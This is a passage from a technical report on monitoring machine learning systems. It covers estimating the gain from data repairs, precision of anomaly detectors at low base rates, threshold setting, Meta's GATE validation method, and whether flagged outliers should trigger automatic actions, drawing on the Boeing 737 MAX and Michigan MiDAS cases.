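The second step matters because the same repair can improve predictions more for one group of customers than for another. In the older batch from the invented F1 example, 60 of the 100 inactive customers and 45 of the 900 active ones leave. The model predicts that everyone with zero activity will leave, which gives an F1 of 0.59. If a failed join then gives 20 percent of the active customers a false zero, the model predicts 280 departures, of which 69 are correct. F1 falls to 0.36, so repairing the join would raise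 it by 0.23.

Now suppose that 300 customers are inactive and each group is as likely to leave as before. F1 is 0.70 without the fault and 0.57 with it, so the repair would raise F1 by only 0.13. A test on the older group alone would overestimate this benefit by 0.10.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on several collections of real data with simulated faults. TableShift, the broadest, contains twelve prediction tasks. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1, in hundredths. "Missing data" covers missing fields and failed joins, and "changed calculations" covers changed mappings and workflow updates.

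| Method | Missing data | Changed calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that F1 has not changed | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Importance weighting | 3.99 | 3.71 |
| Optimal transport | 12.22 | 12.28 |
| Reproduce only the fault | 3.95 | 4.00 |
| Reproduce only the change in population | 3.80 | 3.62 |
| Reproduce both | 2.63 | 2.70 |

Reproducing both changes was usually best on the other datasets too. One exception was a model of loan defaults with missing data, where it gave an average error of 3.39, compared with 2.90 for assuming no change.

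The method also estimated the gain from repairs more accurately. For the KKBox churn model with missing data, its average error was 1.55 points, compared with 2.36 without the population adjustment and 3.25 under the assumption that repairs bring no gain.

In the twelve-week churn simulation, labels arrived after 37 days, so a team would have had to rely on such estimates. In week 6, the method correctly identified the payment mapping as the most valuable repair. The join failure was widespread, but repairing it offered little gain.

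The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the churn rate nearly doubled from the week before. Leest and colleagues could not establish the cause. Customers with the same features may have become more likely to leave. The method would miss such a change because it takes its outcomes from earlier customers.

The main tests again assumed that the team had correctly identified the simulated faults, and no test covered a wrong diagnosis. A team that mistook a real fall in listening for a failed join would copy the wrong change onto its older data, and could end up with a confident estimate of the gain from repairing a join that isn't broken.

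### Known failures and new anomalies in robots

An engineer might take days to trace the source of an outlier, but a robot may need to choose a response during its task. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) built a detector for a four-legged robot that reads gauges. The detector distinguishes successful inspections, known types of failure and new anomalies.

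The detector uses two models that predict the next frame of the robot's video. One was trained on 14 videos of successful inspections and the other on 14 videos of known failures, such as a partly blocked gauge. A large prediction error means the new video is unlike the ones the model was trained on. If only the success model predicts the video well, the detector classifies the inspection as a success. If only the failure model predicts it well, the detector reports a known failure. If both models predict badly, the detector reports an anomaly.

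Each result leads to a different response. After a success, the robot waits for a command to go to the next gauge. After a known failure, the system records the gauge so that the robot can return to it later. If an anomaly comes from a distant, blurry view, the robot zooms in and tries again. However, the anomaly class also includes glare and shadows, which zooming may not fix. The detector identifies video that is new to both models, but it does not identify the cause.

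Ho and colleagues tested the detector on 135 videos from an office and an industrial site. They set each model's threshold from its errors on separate videos of the kind it was trained on. With thresholds at the 90th percentile of those errors, the detector correctly classified about 91 percent of successes, 92 percent of known failures and 91 percent of anomalies. At the 95th percentile, accuracy fell to 76 percent for successes and 77 percent for anomalies, but only to 89 percent for known failures.

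When the thresholds were set at the largest error, the detector recognised 9 percent of successes and none of the known failures or anomalies, because a video gets a class only if its error exceeds at least one threshold, and hardly any errors were that large. Ho and colleagues preferred the 90th percentile because it gave the best balance on these same test videos, so the detector may be less accurate at a new site.

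## How many flags are false alarms

Ho and colleagues measured how often their detector classified each kind of video correctly. But an engineer who receives a flag needs to know the detector's precision, which depends heavily on how rare the problems are.

### From the base rate to precision

Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of requests that need action. The detector flags a share TPR of those requests (the detection rate) and a share FPR of all the others (the false positive rate). Out of N requests, it raises p × TPR × N true flags and (1 − p) × FPR × N false ones. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

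precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Suppose a service receives one million requests a day and 0.1 percent of them, or 1,000, need action. The detector catches 95 percent of those, or 950. It also flags 3 percent of the other 999,000, which adds 29,970 false alarms. Precision is 950 out of 30,920, or about 3 percent, so an engineer would have to open about 33 flags to find one that needs action.

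The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 29,970 | 3.1% |
| Detection rate of 100% | 1,000 | 29,970 | 3.2% |
| Detection rate of 50% | 500 | 29,970 | 1.6% |
| False positive rate of 0.3% | 950 | 2,997 | 24% |
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| Base rate of 1% | 9,500 | 29,700 | 24% |
| Base rate of 0.01% | 95 | 29,997 | 0.3% |

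Raising the detection rate from 95 to 100 percent barely improves precision, the share of flags that are right. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current value helps about as much as making the problems ten times as common. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses the same formula to show that precision falls towards zero as events become rarer, if the detection and false positive rates stay the same.

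The detection rate affects precision more when it is low. *Develop End-to-End Anomaly Detection System* (2024) compares nine models on data with about 8 percent anomalies. One model had a false positive rate of 3 percent, as in the example, but a precision of only 20 percent, because it caught 9 percent of the anomalies. With a detection rate of 95 percent, its precision would have been 73 percent.

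Base rates vary so much that precision measured in one setting is a poor guide to precision in another. According to *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026), anomalies make up 0.6 percent of a dataset from a Bosch production line and 30 percent of one on plant faults. The detector in the example would have a precision of 16 percent on the first and 93 percent on the second.

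In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine learning detectors in that field still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100, with a rare exception at around 1 in 1,000. In the example, those rates would give precisions of 9 and 49 percent, respectively.

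A detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that the outlier scores of ordinary requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of requests needing action follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 3.53. A threshold of 1.88 then flags 95 percent of the requests needing action and 3 percent of the ordinary ones, as in the example. The AUROC is 0.994, but the precision is still 3 percent. Raising the threshold until half the flags were right would lower the detection rate to about 62 percent.

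Accuracy is an even worse guide. In the example, a detector that never flags anything classifies about 99.9 percent of requests correctly, while the detector that catches 950 of the 1,000 problems classifies about 97 percent correctly.

### Setting the threshold

The 3 percent in the example is the default in Hydrosphere's monitoring product. According to its documentation, *Automatic Outlier Detection*, the software flags a request if its outlier score is above the 97th percentile of the scores in the training data. By definition, 3 percent of the training data lie above that point. If live requests resemble the training data, the detector will flag about 3 percent of them too, or 30,000 out of a million, even on a day when nothing is wrong.

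A percentile rule sets in advance how many ordinary requests the detector flags, whether or not any of them need attention. The count can still help detect drift, because a day with 80,000 flags instead of 30,000 suggests that the traffic has changed.

A team can instead choose a false positive rate that it can tolerate. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious software packages, with different settings for different users. For the maintainers of PyPI, a public library of Python packages, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent gave an average of 2.48 true and 2.18 false alerts a day, a precision of 53 percent. For a company checking the packages it used, the researchers accepted a false positive rate of 10 percent to catch 90 percent of attacks.

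In 37 days at the company, the detector raised 46 alerts. All were false because nobody attacked any of the packages, so its precision was zero, but the researchers considered 1.24 false alerts a day acceptable. The reported accuracy of 97.12 percent implies that the detector checked about 1,600 packages and wrongly flagged 2.9 percent of them. The researchers had planned for 10 percent, so a false positive rate measured on one dataset may not hold on another.

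A team can also choose how many alerts it will accept and derive the threshold from that number. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) uses scores that are probabilities, so that an ordinary event has a chance β of scoring below β. If a million ordinary requests arrive in a day and the team can tolerate 100 false flags, it sets the threshold β to 0.0001. Because traffic varies, the method can recompute the threshold every minute. In one test, this lowered the average from 0.64 alerts a minute to 0.43, but also lowered the detection rate.

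None of these rules includes the cost of a mistake. Suppose that checking a flag costs $2 and missing a real problem costs $100. If a request needs action with probability q, checking it is worthwhile when 100q is more than 2, or when q is above 2 percent. At first sight, the detector with 3 percent precision meets this threshold. Its 30,920 checks cost about $62,000 and prevent $95,000 of damage, a net gain of $33,000.

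But 3 percent is an average over all the flags, and requests just above the threshold are much less likely to need action. With the two bell curves from the AUROC example, only about 0.15 percent of them do. If the threshold is raised from 1.88 to 2.62, the share just above it rises to 2 percent. The detector then catches about 820 of the 1,000 problems and raises about 4,400 false flags. Precision is only 16 percent, but the net gain more than doubles, to about $71,000.

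The harm from a false positive or a miss depends on what happens after the detector's decision. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* gives the example of a factory that scraps every part its detector rejects but inspects accepted parts again. A false positive wastes a good part, while the second inspection can catch a defective part the detector missed, so the factory would want a high threshold for rejecting parts.

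Drift detectors often come with conventional thresholds, which can cause many false alarms on small batches. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested five detectors on census data for 30 simulated days without any drift. One was the population stability index (PSI), which divides a feature's values into ranges and compares the share of records in each range with the share in the reference data. At the usual threshold of 0.2, PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, on 12 days when each had 150, and on fewer than two when each had 200.

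Chance explains much of this. With the ten ranges that Singh used, random variation alone produces an average PSI of roughly 9 divided by the batch size. For 50 records that is 0.18, almost at the threshold. The other detectors gave far fewer false alarms, but one of them, maximum mean discrepancy, also detected almost none of the drift that Singh later added.

Singh also tried the Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when there are many tests. The detailed results list the same number of false alarms with and without the correction, so they don't support Singh's conclusion that it substantially reduced them.

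### Correct flags that are still false alarms

The base rate in the formula is the share of requests that need action, which can be much lower than the share that are unusual. Even a perfect outlier detector would flag harmless rarities such as the café. If 5,000 of the million requests are outliers and only 1,000 of those need action, only 20 percent of its flags would need action, and detecting outliers more accurately couldn't raise that precision.

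*Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of ways to reduce false alarms, therefore separates suspicious anomalies from merely rare events. A suspicious event must be distinct or previously unseen, and it must also persist or resemble earlier suspicious cases. This would spare the team false alarms about one-off oddities, but not about the café, which is just as odd every day. To stop those, the team would also have to record that it had already checked the café.

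The same problem arises with drift. Mougan Navarro points out that statistical tests can correctly detect a change in a feature that has no effect on the model's performance, and that a team may then retrain the model unnecessarily. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* proposes a monitor that uses disagreement between predictive models to detect harmful shifts. It is designed not to raise an alarm when the data change but performance doesn't.

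### The alerts that Meta's engineers silenced

False alarms add up when a detector tests every feature separately. If a model has 76 features and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on a given day, the chance of at least one is 53 percent, assuming the features are independent. With 20,000 features, the same rate would produce an average of 200 false alarms a day.

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes data alerts at Meta, where models can have tens of thousands of features. The company first encouraged engineers to set alerts on completeness, the share of a feature's values that are present. These alerts notified the engineer on duty when a feature's completeness fell by more than 30 percent. There were so many false alarms that engineers silenced the alerts. Some got better precision by adjusting the thresholds by hand, but this took a lot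 of work, and the engineers eventually abandoned the method.

Shankar and colleagues wanted a method that could judge a whole day's data without manual tuning, so that engineers could stop Meta from releasing a model retrained on corrupted data. They counted a day's data as corrupted only if a model retrained on it then performed worse, so a broken feature that the model hardly uses would not count.

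Their method, GATE, works as follows:

1. **Summarise each feature.** For each day, GATE computes six statistics for every feature: its completeness, mean, standard deviation, number of different values, share taken by the most common value, and distance from the previous day's distribution.
2. **Compare with the past week.** GATE turns each statistic into a z-score by subtracting its average over the previous seven days and dividing by its standard deviation over those days. If completeness is usually 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and falls to 0.90, the z-score is −5. GATE ignores the sign and uses 5.
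3. **Group correlated features.** GATE puts features whose statistics tend to move together into clusters, and averages the z-scores within each cluster. Each day then has six numbers per cluster instead of six per feature.
4. **Find the nearest past days.** GATE measures how far the day's list of numbers is from those of earlier days, leaving out days already known to be bad. It averages the distances to the closest ones and raises an alert if the average is above a threshold.

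In its third step, GATE removes many of the false alarms by treating related features as one group. For example, a music app might have separate features for whether someone played a song for one, two or five seconds, and a single odd day would trigger alarms for all three. The fourth step allows for regular patterns, since Saturday's data may differ greatly from Friday's but resemble data from earlier Saturdays.

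Averaging can also make GATE miss a broken feature. If one of ten features in a cluster has a z-score of 5 and the other nine have 0.5, the average is only 0.95. Shankar and colleagues say that an engineering bug typically breaks a single feature, but GATE works best if the faults that hurt a model usually affect a whole cluster.

### How well GATE worked

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on data from two Instagram systems that predict whether someone will click on a recommended post or video. Each dataset had at least 20,000 features and covered about 30 days. According to the shorter published version, *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023), the first ran from 5 June to 5 July 2022 and the second from 15 July to 15 August.

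A day counted as a failure if the model's errors rose, its probabilities became less well calibrated or clicks fell, in each case by more than a set limit. The researchers used three sets of limits, from mild to severe, and depending on the set, failures made up 17 to 33 percent of days in the first dataset and 44 to 59 percent in the second.

Shankar and colleagues mainly measured each method's precision at the threshold where it caught 90 percent of failures. They preferred this kind of measure to AUROC because failures are usually rare, so a large change in the number of false alarms can barely move the false positive rate. They compared GATE and several simpler methods with an existing method that also looks for similar past days but doesn't group features or compare them with the previous week.

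The best method had 2.9 times the precision of the existing method on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second, an average of 2.1. GATE was the best or tied for best at every level of severity. When precision was averaged over many thresholds, the existing method did slightly better than GATE on the second dataset.

A ratio doesn't show what share of alerts were right, because a rise from 20 to 42 percent is also a 2.1-fold gain. The smaller gain on the second dataset is expected, since alerting every day would already have been right 44 to 59 percent of the time. These base rates are hundreds of times higher than the 0.1 percent in the single-request example, so GATE's precision can't be used to estimate the precision of a detector that scores single requests.

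A month of data also contains very few failures. At the strictest limits, the first dataset had about five, and a method has to catch all five to reach 90 percent. The failure that is hardest to detect therefore determines the threshold, and one different day could change the result considerably. Shankar and colleagues also chose each threshold using the same days they used to measure precision, so a team that has to choose one in advance may do worse. Both datasets come from one summer at one company, and they share some features.

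In the first week, GATE's alerts seemed almost random because it had too few past days for comparison. Shankar and colleagues suggest using simpler checks until it has enough history.

They report that GATE reduced alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after too many false ones, but give no figures. They describe one case in which it helped engineers find a bug. A model's performance had dropped sharply, and after several days nobody had found the cause. The model had more than 10,000 features, most with at least one abnormal statistic, so a list of abnormal features was useless.

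GATE can rank the clusters by how abnormal they are, then rank the features within each cluster. In one case, many features in the top cluster had names related to audio, which led the engineers to a sound bug. Grouping features can therefore help with diagnosis, but GATE had not predicted this problem, since the model was already performing badly.

### Precision in production

Later reports from companies give precision figures ranging from very high to very low, partly because they count different things.

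*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic checks on new versions of Meta's software. As engineers install a new version on a few servers at a time, the system compares those servers with others that still run the old version. A rise in traffic affects both groups, so it doesn't look like a fault in the new version.

As with the completeness alerts, engineers had stopped investigating noisy checks. Meta began to measure the precision of every check and let engineers test a new threshold on the past 30 days of data before using it. It also improved the default checks, which most teams never changed. Within a year, the false positive rate fell from 12.1 to 2.7 percent. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found the reported rate was only about 0.5 percent too low.

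The engineers reviewed failures, so the rate is probably the share of failed checks that were false alarms, which would put precision at about 97 percent. These checks have two advantages over an outlier detector. They run just after a change that could have broken something, and they have unchanged servers for comparison.

*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) evaluates a system that looks for signs of cyberattacks missed by other alerts. Customers in 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1 percent of them correct. The share judged correct was lowest, at 72.9 percent, for the first stage of an attack, when there is little context and an attacker's login can look like an unusual but innocent one. Customers grade only a few alerts, and the ones they choose may not be typical.

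Alerts at a large internet company were far noisier. For *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected nine days of alerts from four of its cloud systems. Each system produced 1.2 to 3.9 million alerts but had only 114 to 187 real incidents, or about 11,000 to 21,000 alerts per incident. One incident can set off many legitimate alerts, so these ratios don't measure precision. But some systems produced tens of thousands of alerts a day without any failure.

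Many of the alerts came from overly sensitive thresholds, such as a warning whenever a processor was more than 40 percent busy. Others came from events such as a nightly restart. A filter that learned which alerts were constantly present removed 94 to 96 percent of alerts. If it did equally well over the whole nine days, roughly 700 to 1,000 alerts per incident would remain.

About half of the alerts from AlerTiger, LinkedIn's monitor for machine learning models, were correct. Xu and colleagues explain that detectors trained without labelled examples pick up random noise, which produces many false alerts when there are many measurements. They therefore trained AlerTiger on examples that model owners and other experts had labelled.

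None of these figures covers flags on single requests to a deployed model. Naveed and colleagues found that 15 of the 94 sources in their review reported problems with alert quality or thresholds, and 19 offered at least a partial remedy. They still list false and repeated alerts, choosing thresholds, and grouping alerts from the same fault as open problems.

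## The argument against acting on outliers automatically

Even if only 3 percent of its flags are right, a company has to do something with every flagged request, if only let it through. Warnings against acting on outliers automatically combine two claims. The first is that it is risky to use the model's prediction for an outlier before a person has looked at it. The music service did this when it emailed the quiet customer a half-price offer because of a 70 percent estimate. The second is that it is risky to let a flag automatically trigger a step such as rejecting the request, deleting or correcting the record, retraining the model or rolling it back to an earlier version. The service would do this if a program replaced every flagged zero with the customer's usual hour a day.

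Without a reviewer, it is hard to heed the warnings against both using predictions on outliers and acting on flags automatically. The simplest way to avoid using those predictions is to block every flagged one, but that is itself an automatic action. Klaise and colleagues, who give the first warning, also write that finding anomalies in real-world data without labelled examples is far from a solved problem. If a detector often flags the wrong requests, blocking every flagged prediction will block many good ones.

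The argument for putting a person in between has four premises:

1. Predictions are less reliable on outliers than on ordinary inputs.
2. The right response to an outlier from one source is the wrong response to an outlier from another.
3. Automatic steps repeat an error as fast as requests arrive, and can carry it into the next version of the model.
4. A reviewer would catch enough of the errors in time.

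### Unreliable predictions and unreliable fallbacks

Models tend to make more mistakes on unusual inputs, but they still get many of those inputs right. The image classifier that Guérin and colleagues tested correctly classified four in five photographs at twice the normal brightness. The churn model may likewise be right about the café.

Whether to use such a prediction depends on what would replace it. On 1,000 brightened photographs, the classifier makes 196 mistakes. A fallback that is right 90 percent of the time would make 100, and one that is right 70 percent of the time would make 300, so only the first would reduce mistakes. At four times the normal brightness, the classifier is right only 38 percent of the time, and even the weaker fallback would be much more accurate.

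Doing nothing is also a fallback. If the music service withholds offers from customers whose predictions are flagged, it treats them as if they were going to stay. If the model's 70 percent estimates are accurate, most of these customers will leave without receiving an offer.

### One flag, several possible remedies

A team that automates its response to a flagged outlier has to choose that response before knowing what caused the flag. Each of the usual responses works for some causes and does harm for others.

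| Automatic step | When it helps | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the request | The model can't handle the input | The café gets no prediction, although the model was right about it |
| Delete the record from the training data | The record is false | The record is one of the first from a new family plan, and the next model needs it |
| Replace the zero with the customer's usual listening | The phone stopped sending its logs | The customer really stopped listening, and the estimated risk falls back to about 6 percent |
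| Retrain on recent data | Customers have changed | The recording has changed, and the new model learns the fault |
| Roll back the model | A bad update caused the odd prediction | The input was false, and the older model gives the same wrong answer |

The same automatic correction can be useful in one month and damaging in another. In the earlier example, an ordinary month had 210 sudden zeros, and 200 of them were real. A program that replaced them all with normal listening values would repair 10 records and corrupt 200. In the month with the failed join, it would repair 980 and still corrupt 200.

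Some steps avoid this difficulty because they are acceptable whatever the cause. The music service could hold a flagged customer's email until the next day so that an engineer could look for the cause. The delay would do little harm if the zero were real and would prevent an unnecessary discount if it were false. But this works only where waiting does little harm, so it would not work for a car's automatic brake, which must act immediately.

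A company may also know the cause of some flags in advance. If an app release changed the unit for listening time, for example, a program can safely convert the values from that release. The premise about sources therefore counts mainly against automatic steps that depend on an unverified diagnosis.

### Errors that spread

Unlike a person who misreads a single record, a program that misreads a kind of record makes the same mistake on every record of that kind. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. The loss shows how little time people may have to stop a faulty automatic process, although neither an outlier detector nor a learned model caused it.

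Retraining a model on faulty data can cause errors that continue after the fault is fixed. Shankar and colleagues describe a hypothetical fault in which the sound stops working in the newest release of the Facebook app. The audio-related features are wrong for everyone who has updated, and the model that ranks posts may perform worse. If the company retrains the model on data from those days, the new model learns from the broken features. Once engineers fix the sound, the model makes errors again because the correct features no longer match what it learned.

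For example, suppose that people finish a video in 60 percent of viewings with the sound on and 20 percent of muted viewings, and that half of all viewings are muted. A new release accounts for half the viewings of each kind and records all of its viewings as muted. Out of 1,000 viewings, 750 are then recorded as muted, of which 500 were muted and 250 had the sound on. People finish 100 of the 500 muted viewings and 150 of the 250 with the sound on, so the completion rate for viewings recorded as muted is 33 percent instead of 20 percent.

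A model retrained on these data would learn to predict 33 percent for a muted viewing. After the repair, the true figure would return to 20 percent, but the model would keep predicting 33 percent until the company retrained it on good data.

The usual pre-release test would not catch this. A team normally checks a retrained model on recent held-out examples, but here those examples contain the same fault, so 33 percent looks correct. Shankar and colleagues point out that Meta retrains models every few hours or days, while engineers often need longer than that to find a bug and release a fix. A drift alarm that triggered retraining would make matters worse, because the broken feature could set off the alarm and the company would then retrain on the fault even sooner.

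Deleting flagged records can create a different loop. Suppose the detector flags the first customers on a family plan, and a program removes all flagged records from the training data. The next model learns nothing about family plans. If the detector also takes its reference data from the cleaned records, it flags the next family-plan customers too, and the program deletes their records.

Sculley and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data. They warn that such loops are harder to detect when they act gradually, which may happen if a team rarely updates the model. They suggest adding some randomness or shielding part of the data from the model's influence. The music service could, for instance, keep a random tenth of the flagged records. If 500 customers a month joined the family plan, the records of about 50 would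 then reach the training data, where engineers could check them.

However, ignoring flags doesn't prevent these errors. Where retraining runs on a schedule, a company that ignores a correct warning will release the corrupted model. Blocking every flagged model would avoid that, but the model in use would soon be out of date, often because releases were blocked over harmless faults. Shankar and colleagues therefore leave the decision to block a release to the engineers on duty.

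Sculley and colleagues are more favourable to automation. They argue that because the outside world changes in real time, responses must also happen in real time, and that waiting for people to answer alerts can be a fragile strategy when time is short. They think systems that respond without direct human intervention are often well worth building. They offer this as advice from experience and report no experiment. Automation also speeds up wrong actions, but their argument is still a serious objection to requiring review everywhere.

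They also recommend action limits, which don't require a person to review each action. An action limit caps how often a system may take a step, such as bidding on an item or marking a message as spam. The limit should be high enough that ordinary variation doesn't reach it. If the system does reach it, an automatic alert should prompt people to investigate or intervene.

Suppose the music service sends a discount offer to everyone with a sudden zero, up to a limit of 400 offers a month. In the month with the failed join, there are 1,180 zeros, and the system stops after 400 offers. If it processes customers in random order, about 332 active listeners get an unnecessary discount, instead of 980. The limit also delays offers to about 132 of the 200 customers who really have stopped listening. An ordinary month has 210 zeros, so the system doesn't reach the limit, and the ten customers with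 false zeros still get the offer. The limit restricts the number of offers but doesn't check whether each one is justified.

### What each choice costs

The premises don't settle whether a person should review a given flag, because that also depends on what the mistakes cost. Let p be the chance that the flag is right, meaning that something does need fixing. The company can act on the flag automatically, send it to a reviewer or let the prediction through. The expected costs are:

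acting = (1 − p)W

reviewing = R + pD

letting the prediction through = pM

W is the harm from a wrong action, R is the cost of a review, D is the harm from the delay when something really is wrong, and M is the harm from a missed fault.

Suppose that p is 0.03, W is $100, R is $5, D is $500 and M is $2,000. Acting costs 0.97 × 100, or $97. Reviewing costs 5 + 0.03 × 500, or $20. Letting the prediction through costs 0.03 × 2,000, or $60. Review is the cheapest choice, and acting automatically costs more than letting the prediction through.

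If a wrong action costs only $2, as holding an email overnight might, acting costs an average of $1.94 per flag and is by far the best choice, even though 97 percent of the flags are false alarms. Low precision alone therefore doesn't rule out automatic action. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Acting | Reviewing | Letting it through | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
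| None | $97.00 | $20.00 | $60.00 | Reviewing |
| A wrong action costs $2 | $1.94 | $20.00 | $60.00 | Acting |
| Delay costs $1,950 | $97.00 | $63.50 | $60.00 | Letting it through |
| 20% of flags are right | $80.00 | $105.00 | $400.00 | Acting |
| 0.3% of flags are right | $99.70 | $6.50 | $6.00 | Letting it through |

Setting the formulas equal gives the probabilities at which the best choice changes. Reviewing is cheaper than letting the prediction through when p is above R / (M − D), which is 5/1,500, or 0.33 percent. Acting is cheaper than reviewing when p is above (W − R) / (W + D), which is 95/600, or about 16 percent. With the original costs, the company should ignore flags that are less than 0.33 percent likely to be right, review those up to about 16 percent and act automatically on the rest.

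The formula for acting holds only if the automatic step fully repairs the problem whenever the flag is right. Often it doesn't, because the remedy depends on the source of the problem. Suppose a wrong action costs only $2, but the step does nothing for half of the real faults. Those faults add an expected cost of 0.03 × 0.5 × 2,000, or $30, which raises the cost of acting from $1.94 to $31.94 and makes reviewing, at $20, the best choice again.

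The formula for reviewing assumes that the reviewer recognises every real fault and false alarm and always chooses the right remedy. Real reviewers make mistakes, which would raise the cost of review.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer is available. The detector with 3 percent precision raised 30,920 flags a day. If each took five minutes to check, the company would need 322 people working eight hours a day. With fewer reviewers, some flags would wait longer, which increases the harm from delay, or would get no review. The company would still have to decide what its systems should do with those flags.

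### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, show what can happen when software acts on a false reading. The software, MCAS, which was not a learned model, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed too high an angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air).

According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, switching between them from flight to flight. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, another engineer told colleagues that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor data were faulty, but it did not do so on either of the flights that crashed.

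The first was Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes the recorded data. The left sensor showed an angle about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds, and the pilots used switches to move it back. About five seconds after they stopped, MCAS moved it again. Later in the flight, this happened more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few movements.

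The sensor fault was a recording fault from an earlier repair. The US aviation regulator's final review (FAA, 2020) cites the Indonesian investigators' finding that the repair had left the replacement sensor miscalibrated and that nobody had noticed. The design of MCAS made the error worse because each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its position. Repeated commands could therefore add up to more than the pilots could counter with the control column alone.

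On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the left sensor's reading was 59 degrees higher than the right's. The crew apparently switched off the electric control of the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but the aircraft stayed out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the control column. The recorded data suggest that the electric control was on again shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

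These crashes are strong evidence that acting on an unusual input without checking it is risky. Comparing the reading with the second sensor's would have shown that something was wrong, although not which sensor to believe. The aircraft was supposed to have an alert for such disagreements, but according to the FAA, it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. The crashes are much weaker evidence against letting an outlier flag trigger an automatic action, because MCAS acted on the reading itself and no outlier detector was involved.

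They also cast doubt on the idea that a person will catch errors in time. The pilots could override MCAS, but only after it had acted. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, although a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

The simulator tests for Boeing's safety assessment were also easier than the real situation. According to the NTSB, Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots therefore did not face the other effects of such a fault, which included warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and a control column that shook to signal a stall.

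On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, different pilots had faced the same 20-degree error, switched off the electric control and landed safely. But the next crew didn't benefit fully from their experience. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators' list of contributing factors, one of which was that the aircraft's log didn't mention the continuous shaking or the procedure the pilots had used.

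The remedies included changes to the automation itself. The updated MCAS uses both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high and leaves the pilots enough control to counter it. Another new monitor automatically detects and blocks wrong stabiliser commands from the flight computers. The FAA required that safe flight after a foreseeable stabiliser failure no longer depend on how quickly the pilots carried out a procedure. In this case, delay does almost as much harm as a missed fault, so review can't be the main protection.

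Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for a military tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick. On the 737 MAX, however, Boeing raised the stabiliser's maximum movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during development. This makes it useful to compare automatic actions with different limits, as well as automatic action with human control.

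### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. MiDAS was not a learned model either. It followed fixed rules, and it turned mismatches between records into accusations. The federal US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes the process:

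1. **Compare records.** MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported for each quarter with the benefits people had claimed. A mismatch produced a flag.
2. **Send questions.** The flag triggered a questionnaire about whether the person had intentionally given false information. People who had chosen electronic contact got only a general email telling them to check their account.
3. **Decide.** If no answer arrived within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS found intentional fraud by default. It also found fraud if the person chose certain answers, such as "I needed the money", even if they denied any intent.
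4. **Collect.** The system demanded the benefits back, with interest and a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the person didn't pay, the agency could take tax refunds and part of their wages.

Staff could carry out some of these steps, but the system could also find a mismatch and issue a demand for money without anyone considering whether the person had meant to deceive.

The way MiDAS calculated weekly wages caused some of the mismatches. When an employer didn't report weekly earnings, MiDAS divided the quarter's wages equally across all 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would record $500 of wages in every week, including the eight without work. This was a recording fault, because the weekly figures were false even though the employer's total was correct.

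The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70 percent (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made by itself and 44 percent of the 22,589 that the computer had passed to an investigator.

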